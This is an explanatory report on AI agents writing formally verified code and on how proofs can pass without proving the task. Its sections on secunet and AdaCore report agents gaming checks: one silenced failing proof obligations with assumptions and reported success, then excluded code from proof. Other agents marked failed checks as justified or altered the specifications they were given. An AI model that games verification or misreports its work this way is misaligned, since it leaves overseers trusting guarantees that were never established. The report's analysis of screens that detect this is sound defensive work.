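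The secunet versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA have only Silver proofs and known-answer tests. A fault that gives wrong results on rare inputs without causing a run-time error could pass both.

### An encoder that was right for one size

FrodoKEM is a post-quantum scheme for sending a secret key, and its encoder packs a random secret into a table of numbers. *FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2025) specifies an 8 × 8 table for all three sizes of the scheme. From smallest to largest, the sizes store two, three and four bits in each of the 64 entries, for secrets of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

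The agent's encoder always stored two bits per table entry, which is too few for the table to hold a 192-bit secret. Only the known-answer tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

The verifier had proved only that FrodoKEM had no run-time errors. Philipp presents this case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it seems more accurate to say that the relevant specification was missing. A postcondition that decoding must return the whole secret would have failed for the larger sizes, but it would not catch every encoding error. If an agent used the same wrong bit order in the encoder and the decoder, the secret would still come back intact, but other FrodoKEM programs could not read the encoded secret.

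### Two swapped fields in SSH

The SSH defect passed even more checks. When two computers connect, they agree on a shared secret K and compute a hash H of the opening messages. They then derive several keys from these values. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *SSH Transport Layer Protocol*, give the formula

key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ means joining the values end to end and X is a letter from A to F that identifies which key to compute. The agent swapped two fields:

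key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

Both versions are valid computations, so neither causes a run-time error. The opening exchange also worked, because the server proves its identity there by signing H, which the agent's program computed correctly. The derived keys come into use only after each side has announced the switch. The first packet encrypted with them therefore failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

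A test between two copies of the agent's program would have passed, because both would have derived the same wrong keys. The swap probably didn't make the keys easier to guess, since an attacker still wouldn't know K, but it left the program unable to connect to anyone else's.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read, so that a mistake like this would cause a proof to fail. He also proposes adding Tamarin, a protocol verifier, to check that messages stay secret, though he says this would address a different problem from the swapped fields.

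Human experts also write wrong specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with formally verified parts. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the specification of ML-KEM. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, a party to the cryptographic library dispute described earlier, so the paper is not a disinterested survey.

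### Comparing independent programs

Comparison with OpenSSH exposed the swapped fields without anyone having to predict that mistake. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns such comparisons into a systematic search. Its agents alter digital certificates and login tokens, then submit each one to many libraries that implement the same standard. If a few libraries accept an input that the others reject, those few may have a security flaw.

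The search covered 47 libraries and found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, which provides encrypted connections for billions of devices. A program should accept a server's certificate only if a chain of other certificates links it to an authority the program already trusts. While checking a chain, wolfSSL temporarily loads the intermediate certificates. It should remove any that do not lead to a trusted authority, but it used an optional label to find them. A certificate without the label stayed loaded and could make a false server appear genuine.

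Two other libraries rejected the same chains. The wolfSSL maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaw. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited wolfSSL without reporting the flaw that this comparison found. Villa and colleagues count more than 100 findings, but most concern applications that use the libraries, and they were still investigating those.

Standards sometimes allow different behaviour, so a disagreement between programs is not always a fault. A person reviewed every report before the team sent it. The method also misses any mistake that all the programs share.

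AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026) describes an agent that translated part of a drone-control system from C++ into SPARK, with tests comparing the two versions. The C++ code contained errors, such as calculating a negative width for the area a sensor could see. The agent copied these errors and sometimes changed its own code to match oddities in the original. Because the tests used the C++ results as the correct answers, they rewarded this copying and could not reveal the shared errors. The engineer found the errors only when investigating why the SPARK version was difficult to prove.

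Philipp proposes having several agents independently implement the same standard, then comparing their programs. This would help only if the agents made different mistakes. Two agents built on the same model might misread a standard in the same way, and the project did not test whether they do.

### Why a correct result can still leak a secret

A functional proof concerns what a program returns, but an attacker may also measure how long the program takes to run. For example, FrodoKEM's security depends on adding small random errors that must stay secret. The program chooses the size of each error by drawing a random number t and counting the entries in a fixed table that are smaller than t.

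The table for the smallest version begins with 4,643 and 13,363. If t is 10,000, only the first entry is smaller, so the error has size 1. The program could save time by stopping at 13,363, because every later entry is larger. With this shortcut it would always give the correct result, so it could still be proved functionally correct. But it would make two comparisons for an error of size 1 and six for an error of size 5, so its running time would reveal something about the secret. Longa and colleagues therefore require the program to go through the whole table every time.

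Constant-time code has a running time that doesn't depend on secrets. The secunet project tested for this with two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and sent any failure back to the agent, as it did with failed proofs. TIMECOP marks secret data as uninitialized. According to a tool description by crocs-muni, an existing memory checker then warns if the program uses that data to choose a branch or a memory address. Dudect measures running times on the actual machine and tests statistically whether they depend on the input, as *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017) explains.

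Like a privacy audit, these tools can reveal a leak but can't rule one out. TIMECOP checks only the code that runs during the test, and dudect's measurements apply only to the machine tested. The secunet report lists timing checks for AES, X25519, Ed25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but none for ML-DSA or the other post-quantum signature schemes.

A machine-checked proof of constant time is possible in principle. It would show that two runs with different secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. Relational privacy proofs similarly compare runs on neighbouring datasets. Philipp calls such a constant-time proof a useful extension. The proof would also have to account for the compiler, which can add secret-dependent branches that aren't in the source code.

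### An agent that silenced its proof obligations

During the first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent could not get some proof obligations to pass, so it turned them into trusted assumptions with "pragma Assume" and reported success. A human reviewer noticed the assumptions.

The resulting guarantee was unproved, but the report doesn't say whether any of the assumed statements was false. It also doesn't say how many proof obligations the agent had assumed instead of proving. Nor does it quote the agent's message, so readers can't tell whether the agent disclosed the assumptions or what it had concluded about the code.

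The project then added a rule to the skill file that forbids using an assumption to silence an obligation that fails because the code or its contracts are too weak. This stopped the agent from adding such assumptions, but it then excluded code from proof "in many places". The effect was similar, because GNATprove does not check excluded code. A count of established obligations can't reveal this problem, since excluded code produces no obligations.

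A complete ban on exclusions would not work, because SPARK can't model some necessary operations, such as opening a network connection or getting random numbers from the operating system. The project therefore relies on the written rule and human review, although software can at least flag trusted assumptions, as a screening tool for Dafny does.

AdaCore saw similar behaviour in its drone-control trial, where an agent also suppressed failures that it had been asked to resolve. The agent failed to prove that its code had no run-time errors and filled the program with annotations that marked the failed checks as justified. AdaCore does not say that the agent reported success, so its post supports only part of the secunet account.

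Philipp concludes that an agent will exploit a weak check and that developers need feedback the agent can't fake. The two incidents support this warning but don't show how often agents exploit weak checks. The secunet report also warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Nobody separately audited the agents' tests, so the trials against independent programs are stronger evidence.

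### How much work the agents saved

The report estimates, from one comparison, that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to implement FrodoKEM and prove that it had no run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for the same task, a factor of 40. Including more of the time spent on review and on the skill file raises the total to about 12 hours and lowers the factor to about 20.

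This is good evidence that the agents saved a lot of time on FrodoKEM, but the exact factor is unreliable. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and an experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks. The comparison also covers only a Silver proof, so it doesn't apply to proofs of functional correctness, which Apple says take a "tremendous investment of time and deep expertise".

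FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and the SSH prototype together cost 150 euros in model fees and took about 16 hours of supervision. Later components needed similar effort, and the agents produced several of them in one run with little supervision.

AdaCore's trial went much less smoothly. The agent quickly wrote about a thousand lines of SPARK, but an engineer then worked with it on and off for a couple of weeks to prove most of the code free of run-time errors. Some of the difficulty came from errors in the original C++ code and from floating-point arithmetic, which automatic solvers handle poorly. Cryptographic code mostly uses whole numbers, so it may suit this way of working unusually well.

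The skill file may also explain part of the difference. AdaCore's agent began without one, and after the engineer drafted one, an agent completed the same proof automatically. A team's first project could therefore take far more work than its later ones. AdaCore's account of the initial failure is more credible because the company develops SPARK and has an interest in showing that agents work well with it.

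The secunet figures come from a single author at the company that ran the project, and nobody seems to have repeated the work. The report says the agents completed every component they attempted, but it describes the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix software as prototypes. The proofs also assume that the compiler translates the source code correctly, which proofs about the compiled program would not need to assume.

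Secunet published the code, proofs and skill files, so others can check much of the work. Rerunning GNATprove, which takes hours, would confirm that it accepts the programs. A reviewer would still have to search for assumptions and code excluded from proof, and compare the contracts with the published standards.

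## Dafny programs that verify without proving the task

A program can also pass a verifier because its specification requires almost nothing. Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens when a language model writes programs in Dafny. In one pipeline, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

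Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list. A specification file defines a correct answer with a predicate, which is a function that returns true or false. A second file contains the method:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, although it always returns 0. MaxCorrect is a good definition of a maximum, but the method has no postcondition that refers to it. Dafny therefore proves only that the method finishes and causes no run-time errors.

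In the next version, the method has a postcondition, but the predicate is too weak:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this version too. For the list 5, 3, 7 the method returns 0, which satisfies the predicate because 0 is not negative. If the postcondition used the stronger predicate, Dafny would reject the method.

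These examples are simplified from Vempaty and colleagues, who propose three measures instead of a single "verified" score. Acceptance means the verifier accepts the program. Binding means at least one postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification file. Fidelity means the specification captures what the user asked for. The method without a postcondition passes only acceptance, and the method with the weak predicate passes acceptance and binding but not fidelity.

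A simple program can check binding in under ten milliseconds because it only looks for predicate names. The result is a rough guide to the quality of a specification. The earlier Dafny method for the larger of two numbers fails the check because its postconditions name no predicate, even though its specification is complete. A postcondition that names an always-true predicate passes.

### A pipeline with almost no postconditions

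For their first experiment, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In that pipeline, a user asks for a Python program, a model writes it in Dafny, and Dafny verifies it and translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of coding problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
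| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that pass the binding check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Most of the programs worked anyway. Of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that Dafny accepted, 1,519 passed the ordinary tests and 1,270 passed an extended set. A claim that Dafny had verified that all 1,625 solved their tasks would be false for the 355 that failed the extended tests. It would be unsupported for nearly all the others, because Dafny had no postcondition to check.

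The prompt is the most likely reason for the missing postconditions. It contains an example by Li and colleagues in which the method has no postcondition and a separate routine runs it on a few inputs, with the correct results given in Dafny's "expect" statements. The verifier assumes that these results are correct, and the translated program checks them only when it runs. Claude copied this pattern. Vempaty and colleagues therefore attribute the fault to the "verified" score rather than to the pipeline, which works as its designers described.

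They haven't shown that the prompt is the cause, since they didn't compare it with one that asks for postconditions. They also tested only one model, so the figures don't show how often other models leave out postconditions. Still, the results are consistent with the prompt being the cause. On harder problems, Claude wrote postconditions about twice as often, but the share that passed the binding check hardly changed, which is what we would expect if the prompt never showed a postcondition that names a predicate.

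On HumanEval, 80.2% of the programs with a postcondition passed their tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. This doesn't show that writing postconditions makes code worse, because Claude may have written them mainly for difficult tasks, and only 86 HumanEval programs had any.

### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

The second experiment used the researchers' pipeline, VCG, in which seven AI agents plan a program, write its specification, code and proof, and translate the result from Dafny into Rust. VCG runs the binding check automatically and sends failures back for repair. The researchers added the check after about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it in an internal audit, though they give no counts for that audit.

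They ran VCG on the 208 short tasks in MBPP-Rust and on 687 LeetCode problems from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that pairs programming-contest problems with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Every component of a "fully verified" program had a proof that passed the binding check.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
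| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could come from a weak specification, or from an error in the translation to Rust, in the code that passes data between the tests and the program, or in the tests themselves. A correct program can also fail because it is too slow. Vempaty and colleagues list these possible causes but don't estimate how much each contributes.

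Verified programs can fail many tests just because they are too slow. In *AxDafny*, models wrote Dafny programs for specifications that the researchers supplied. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 38 passed the original tests after translation to Python, 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications described the right answer but set no limit on running time, and the translation also made some operations slower.

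Vempaty and colleagues also examined the specifications of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed the benchmark's specification checks.

That leaves 781 programs that seem to work but whose proofs may not establish what the task required. The number with inadequate specifications is probably lower, because the benchmark requires a precondition equivalent to its own. A program whose proof covers more inputs than necessary therefore fails, even though its guarantee is better. The researchers don't report how many programs failed for this reason.

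### Checking that the task hasn't changed

A model can make its job easier by altering the specification it was given. Xie and colleagues gave ten models correct code and its specification and asked only for the missing proof. According to their error counts, GPT-5.5 changed the code or the specification in about 31% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 in about 25%. They rejected all of these answers but don't report how many of the changes made the proof easier, so some may have been harmless.

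The usual check compares the task before and after the model's edits. *AxDafny* extracts the preconditions and postconditions from the original file and requires all of them to appear in the model's file. This comparison misses changes to the definitions that postconditions use. In the maximum example, the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` could stay the same while the definition of `MaxCorrect` became weaker. *AxDafny* therefore also has a language model look for such changes, which is less reliable than a mechanical comparison.

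A stricter screen for Verus also compares the definitions. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that prove properties of distributed systems, such as databases that run on several servers. Its screen uses lynette, a tool from an earlier project, to parse the task and the answer. The function signatures, preconditions, postconditions, definitions and executable code must match. The model can add material for the proof but can't delete anything.

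When they compared different models, they removed the problem by having each model return only the body of the proof, which their software inserted into the original file.

None of these comparisons can reveal an error in the original task. They also need an original specification, which neither of Vempaty and colleagues' experiments had, because the model or the agents wrote the specification themselves.

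### Checking for new assumptions

A model can leave the task unchanged and still make the proof empty by adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In the extreme case, the model assumes "false". Every statement follows from "false", so the verifier then accepts any claim in the program.

*AxDafny* searches the text of the model's Dafny file for four constructs: "assume", which declares a fact true; "axiom", which does the same for a lemma or function; "verify false", which turns off checking; and "extern", which marks code that Dafny can't inspect. Verus has a built-in "no-cheating" option that rejects similar constructs, and Xie and colleagues used it for every proof in their benchmark.

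Strelbytska and colleagues reject an assumption only if it is in the answer but not in the task, so a task can keep the assumptions it needs. They also check for assumptions under another name. The agent that writes the proof runs under a separate user account and can't change the checks or approve its own work.

These screens would flag an agent that adds assumptions to avoid proof obligations, but they don't check the assumptions already in the original task. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) shows how many there can be. The researchers translated 488 mathematics problems into Dafny, along with a library of 174 standard facts that the proofs could use. Dafny initially accepted 160 of these facts without proof. The researchers later proved 128 of them, 58 with no proof text and 70 with proofs from a language model, which left 32 unproved.

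A separate file declares 81 mathematical definitions by listing their properties, which Dafny also accepts without proof. The definition of the logarithm, as printed in the paper, seems to contradict itself. It makes log(x) positive exactly when x is above 1, negative exactly when x is between 0 and 1, and zero exactly when x is 1, but it doesn't require x to be positive. log(−1) would then have to be a number that is not positive, negative or zero. No such number exists, so a proof that mentions log(−1) could establish any claim. The full file may contain a restriction that the printed version omits.

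Dafny solved 201 of the 488 problems without any help. When Bakšys and colleagues removed the file containing such definitions, it still solved 142. An error in that file could therefore affect only the other 59 solutions.

### A true statement about a system that can't start

In one of Strelbytska and colleagues' cases, a program passed both kinds of screen but proved nothing useful. The task came from a public description of a protocol that servers use to elect a leader. The agent had to prove that two servers are never leaders in the same election term.

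The agent first argued that the property was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. A second agent, assigned to review such claims, found that the first step was impossible. To begin an election, a server had to send a message to each of the others. The description required the new set of messages to equal both the old set plus the message to server b and the old set plus the message to server c. These requirements can't both be met, so no election can begin in a cluster of three or more servers.

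The agent then proved that there are never two leaders, which is vacuously true because nobody can be elected. The proof was valid, and the agent did not change the task or add assumptions, because the fault was already in the original description.

Strelbytska and colleagues also checked for empty tasks mechanically by giving Verus each task with a blank proof. If Verus accepted the blank proof, they discarded the task as trivial or vacuous. This removed 1,235 of 13,608 tasks from one set that a language model had translated. The test doesn't distinguish an empty statement from an easy one. Dafny's automatic solver proved 38.9% of the test problems in *MINIF2F-DAFNY* with blank proofs, and these were ordinary mathematics problems. The test would also have kept the election task, because showing that no election could begin required a real proof. Similar vacuity checks exist for Lean.

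### Running postconditions on wrong answers

Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, tests a postcondition by running it, whereas the other screens compare or search the text. It translates the postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. The researchers run this program on outputs they know are wrong. If it returns true for any of them, the postcondition is too weak.

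The wrong outputs came from three sources. A language model planted plausible bugs in a correct program, a standard tool made small mechanical edits to the code, and a script altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem had 2,610 wrong outputs.

In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1, −1 if the number is absent. The original postcondition set requirements for positions equal to −1 and for positions of 0 or more. When the number was in the list, it didn't rule out other negative values, so it accepted −9, −8. The researchers fixed this by requiring each position to be −1 or at least 0.

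Claude Opus 4.7 later attempted the same problem from the description alone. It wrote a valid proof and a correct program that passed every test. But the only postcondition was that the result has two entries, which a program that always returned the pair 0, 0 would also have met. Testing the postcondition on wrong answers revealed this weakness. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification, but Verus rejected its proof. A score based only on whether the proof was accepted would have rated Claude's answer above GPT-5.5's.

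Post2Exe could translate 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions, and it found that 60 of these were too weak. It can't translate a condition that covers infinitely many values, such as one that begins "for every integer k". Experts reviewed the other 152 by hand and found 13 more that were too weak. The untranslated postconditions tend to belong to harder problems. Among the LeetCode problems, Post2Exe couldn't translate 5.3% of the postconditions for easy problems and 18.0% of those for hard ones.

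Even when the tool can translate a postcondition, it detects a weakness only if one of the wrong outputs happens to satisfy that postcondition. It doesn't check preconditions, so a specification that wrongly excludes some inputs can pass. The researchers check preconditions separately.

Human reviewers can miss weak postconditions too. In a problem about tomato and cheese slices, the correct answer is a pair of numbers if a solution exists and an empty list otherwise. The original postcondition limited when a program could return a pair but never required it to return one, so a program that always returned an empty list would have met it. The two reviewers initially disagreed about whether the postcondition needed correction.

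### How often models write faulty specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. In one part of the test, each model wrote a specification from a description in ordinary language, and the researchers compared it with their own.

A postcondition can be wrong in two ways. Let P be the correct precondition, Q the correct postcondition and Q̂ the model's version. For every input x and output y, the model's version must satisfy

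P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y),

or it is too weak and accepts some wrong answers. It must also satisfy

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q̂(x, y),

or it is too strong and rejects some right ones. *VERINA* calls these two properties soundness and completeness. VeriContest uses the same two words the other way round, so scores for "completeness" from the two benchmarks don't measure the same thing.

One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the position is 2, counting from 0, the result should be 1, 2, 4, 5. A full postcondition states that the list gets one item shorter, the items before the position stay the same, and the items after it move one position earlier. A specification that omits the first part may accept 1, 2, 4. One that omits the second may accept 2, 2, 4, 5, and one that omits the third may accept 1, 2, 4, 4. The benchmark includes all three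 wrong answers.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that passed in both directions 52.3% of the time. Ye and colleagues report that about 24.1% of the specifications from a smaller model, o4-mini, did not compile, and that counterexamples refuted another 21.3%. So at least 28% of those that compiled were wrong.

The researchers had hoped to judge specifications by proof, but the models of the time could prove only 3.7% of o4-mini's specifications correct. Tests accepted about half. A person checked 20 randomly chosen specifications that the tests had accepted but the proof attempt had failed on, and found all 20 correct. With a sample that small, the tests' error rate in such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

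These models are from early 2025. VeriContest has newer figures, and its error counts separate harmless failures from dangerous ones. The verifier rejects a specification with a syntax error, so that error misleads nobody, but a well-formed specification that is wrong can lead to a valid proof of the wrong property. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and error shares.

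| Model | Correct | Syntax error | Well formed but wrong | Share of well-formed specifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 31% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 35% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 51% | 41% | 84% |

Most of GPT-5.5's well-formed errors were in preconditions. Some of these may be harmless, because the benchmark also rejects preconditions that allow too many inputs. The models had one attempt and no feedback from the verifier, so an agent that can revise its work would make far fewer syntax errors. That feedback helps less with a wrong specification, because the verifier has no access to what the user wanted.

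A coding agent wrote most of the benchmark's 1,006 specifications, and people wrote the rest. Human review and Post2Exe together found faults in 132 of them (13.1%). Xie and colleagues don't rule out that some errors remain.

Proof writing has improved much faster than these figures suggest. In May 2026, the best model wrote an accepted VeriContest proof on its first attempt only about 14% of the time. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems derived from 1,007 VeriContest problems. The model could revise each proof up to 40 times, but 71% passed the first official check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

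The two text-based screens required the theorem to remain byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof to use only Lean's three standard axioms. Both ran after the translation from Verus to Lean, so neither would catch an error in the translated specification.

To look for such errors, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated specifications on VeriContest's correct and incorrect answers. These tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications and were inconclusive for the other 349. An AI agent reviewed some of those 349 against the Verus originals and found no errors. Two groups, totaling 178 specifications, were only spot-checked, with 20 reviewed from each. About 138 specifications therefore seem to have had neither a completed test nor an individual review, although Lean accepted a proof for each.

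## No-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Each VeriContest problem needs its own specification, and an error in it can make a valid proof worthless. In October 2026, Anthropic and a verification company called Theorem announced a project that largely avoids this problem by proving the same simple property, that the code doesn't crash, for many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved this for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points and fill about 180 million lines of Rocq, the proof language that Haselwarter and colleagues used for differential privacy. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

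### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, that is, on huge numbers of generated inputs. OSS-Fuzz has found more than 50,000 bugs this way. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that passes the generated bytes to the library. For an imaginary image library, it might look like this in C:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
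  Image *img = decode_image(data, size);
  if (img != NULL) {
    assert(img->width > 0);
    free_image(img);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with new data. The test fails if the library crashes, uses memory it shouldn't, or returns an image whose width is zero. The fuzzer can try so many inputs because nobody has to supply the correct image for each one.

The theorem makes the same demand for all inputs up to a size limit. In simplified form, it is

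for every input d under 64 MB, Run(P, d) ends in a normal exit.

Here P is the compiled program, including the entry point and the library code, and Run is its execution in a mathematical model of the computer. No fuzzer could check this by brute force, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, software automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs.

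A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Rocq's kernel checks every step, so nobody has to read all 180 million lines, which would take almost six years at one line per second, day and night. Unless the kernel has a bug, a reviewer only needs to examine the theorem and the model of the computer.

### Why the proofs concern machine code

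Unlike the SPARK proofs, a proof about the compiled program doesn't require trusting the compiler. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that source-level proofs need a separate model for every programming language, while compiled programs can all share one model of the processor. The approach also works on existing libraries, so nobody has to rewrite them in a language such as Dafny or SPARK.

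The project's programs are static, meaning each file contains all the supporting code it uses, so the proofs cover that code too. A memory error like the one kirancodes.me reported in the Lean runtime would be within the scope of such a proof.

Anthropic and Theorem compiled the libraries for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model. Leip's company, Zellic, and its partner V12 used AI models and human experts to produce a proof about a static x86 program running under Linux. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to finish.

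A proof that the RISC-V version of a library is safe doesn't establish that the x86 version is safe, even if both come from the same source code. In C, for example, the type "char" can normally hold negative numbers on x86 Linux but not on RISC-V Linux. Suppose a program uses a char to look up an entry in a table of 256. The byte 200 selects entry 200 on RISC-V, but on x86 it selects entry −56, which is outside the table. Some media libraries also contain hand-written x86 routines, which a RISC-V version leaves out. Still, many bugs would affect both versions, so the RISC-V proof is useful evidence about the x86 one.

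### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

Suppose a file format stores the length n of a text in a 32-bit field. The program reserves n + 1 bytes of memory, including one for an end marker, and copies the text into them. To prove the copy is safe, Claude has to show that the reserved space is large enough, which requires n + 1 to be greater than n.

In 32-bit arithmetic, this is false only when n is 4,294,967,295, because the computer then calculates n + 1 as 0. The program reserves no space and writes the text over other data. Nothing in the code rules out this value, so the proof can't continue, and the missing fact shows where the bug is. If a programmer adds a check that n is no larger than the rest of the file, n must be below 64 MB and the proof can continue.

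A random 32-bit number has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being the dangerous value. Fuzzers might still find this bug because they deliberately try extreme values. They are more likely to miss a crash that requires several unusual values at once.

A proof can also get stuck because Claude hasn't found the right argument. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it couldn't prove. The 239 entry points are therefore the ones it proved, and the remaining targets may contain bugs or may just be hard to prove.

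According to OpenNET, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A logic error blocks a no-crash proof only if it can cause a failure such as a broken assertion, so Claude may have noticed some of these errors just by reading the code.

When Claude had to change a library to complete a proof, the theorem holds for the changed version, and anyone still running the old release has no such guarantee. The materials Anthropic is publishing include proofs for the targets that needed no changes, and outsiders can check those proofs themselves.

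Planting known bugs in a library is one way to compare proof with fuzzing. Suppose random testing misses five of seven planted bugs and proof misses none. Proof's perfect score would not be very surprising, because if a planted bug can crash the program on an input under 64 MB, the no-crash theorem is false and a correct checker can't accept a proof of it. The score would be perfect even if Claude failed to prove anything, so how often Claude can prove the theorem for a correct program would matter just as much.

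The result for random testing would be more informative, but there are only seven bugs. Even if they were a random sample of real bugs, the true share that random testing misses could be from 29% to 96%, at 95% confidence. The result would also depend on how long the fuzzer ran and how well hidden the bugs were.

### What the guarantee covers

For each of the 239 entry points, the theorem guarantees that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. This guarantee applies only to a single-threaded static program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

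| Condition | What the theorem does not cover |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| 239 entry points | Library functions that the fuzz tests never call, and options they never use |
| Single-threaded program | Faults that occur when several parts of a program run at once |
| Static program | Programs that load shared libraries when they start, as most Linux software does |
| Fixed amount of memory | Computers that give the program more or less memory |
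| Model of Linux | Ways in which real Linux differs from the model |
| Model of a RISC-V processor | Other processors, and hardware that misbehaves |
| Normal exit | Whether the output is correct |

The last row is the largest gap for most users, because an image decoder that returned a black square for every file would still satisfy the theorem.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as a rule that each voter can vote only once. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because a universal property needs hardly any new specification for each one. To prove that the libraries produce correct output, someone would have to define correct output for each. Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published its research on finding logic bugs by other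 means.

The project did include two proofs about correct behaviour. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote, in Rust, an interpreter for part of Python and proved with Verus that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard interpreter.

The second proof depends on a formal description of CPython's behavior, which could be wrong. The two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. OpenNET attributes all of the roughly 850 differences to known edge cases. The comparison is good evidence that the description is accurate for the kinds of programs the generator produced.

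### The objection from Runtime Verification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They published this three weeks before Anthropic and Theorem's announcement, in response to a different use of Claude. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of proposed repairs.

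Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the method excellent for finding them. But they say it can't show that the code is correct, because Claude wrote its own description of the code. Such a description might omit an error path, and the proofs would still pass.

In one test they cite, Claude had to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude essentially returned the published description of Raft, the protocol Etcd uses. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

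The theorem can also be wrong even when the model is right. In another of their examples, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, which made the false claim provable because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5.

Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has a commercial interest in the view that proofs need expert specifications. But their argument doesn't depend on their authority. The election protocol that Strelbytska and colleagues studied had the same fault as the claim about 3^x, in that its conditions could never be met.

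The objection is weaker against the no-crash proofs than against Cherny's. The theorems are about the compiled programs themselves, so Claude didn't have to describe the libraries in another language. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude couldn't quietly replace a hard property with an easy one. But a weak fuzz test still produces a weak theorem. If an entry point never calls the function that contains a bug, the proof will succeed despite the bug.

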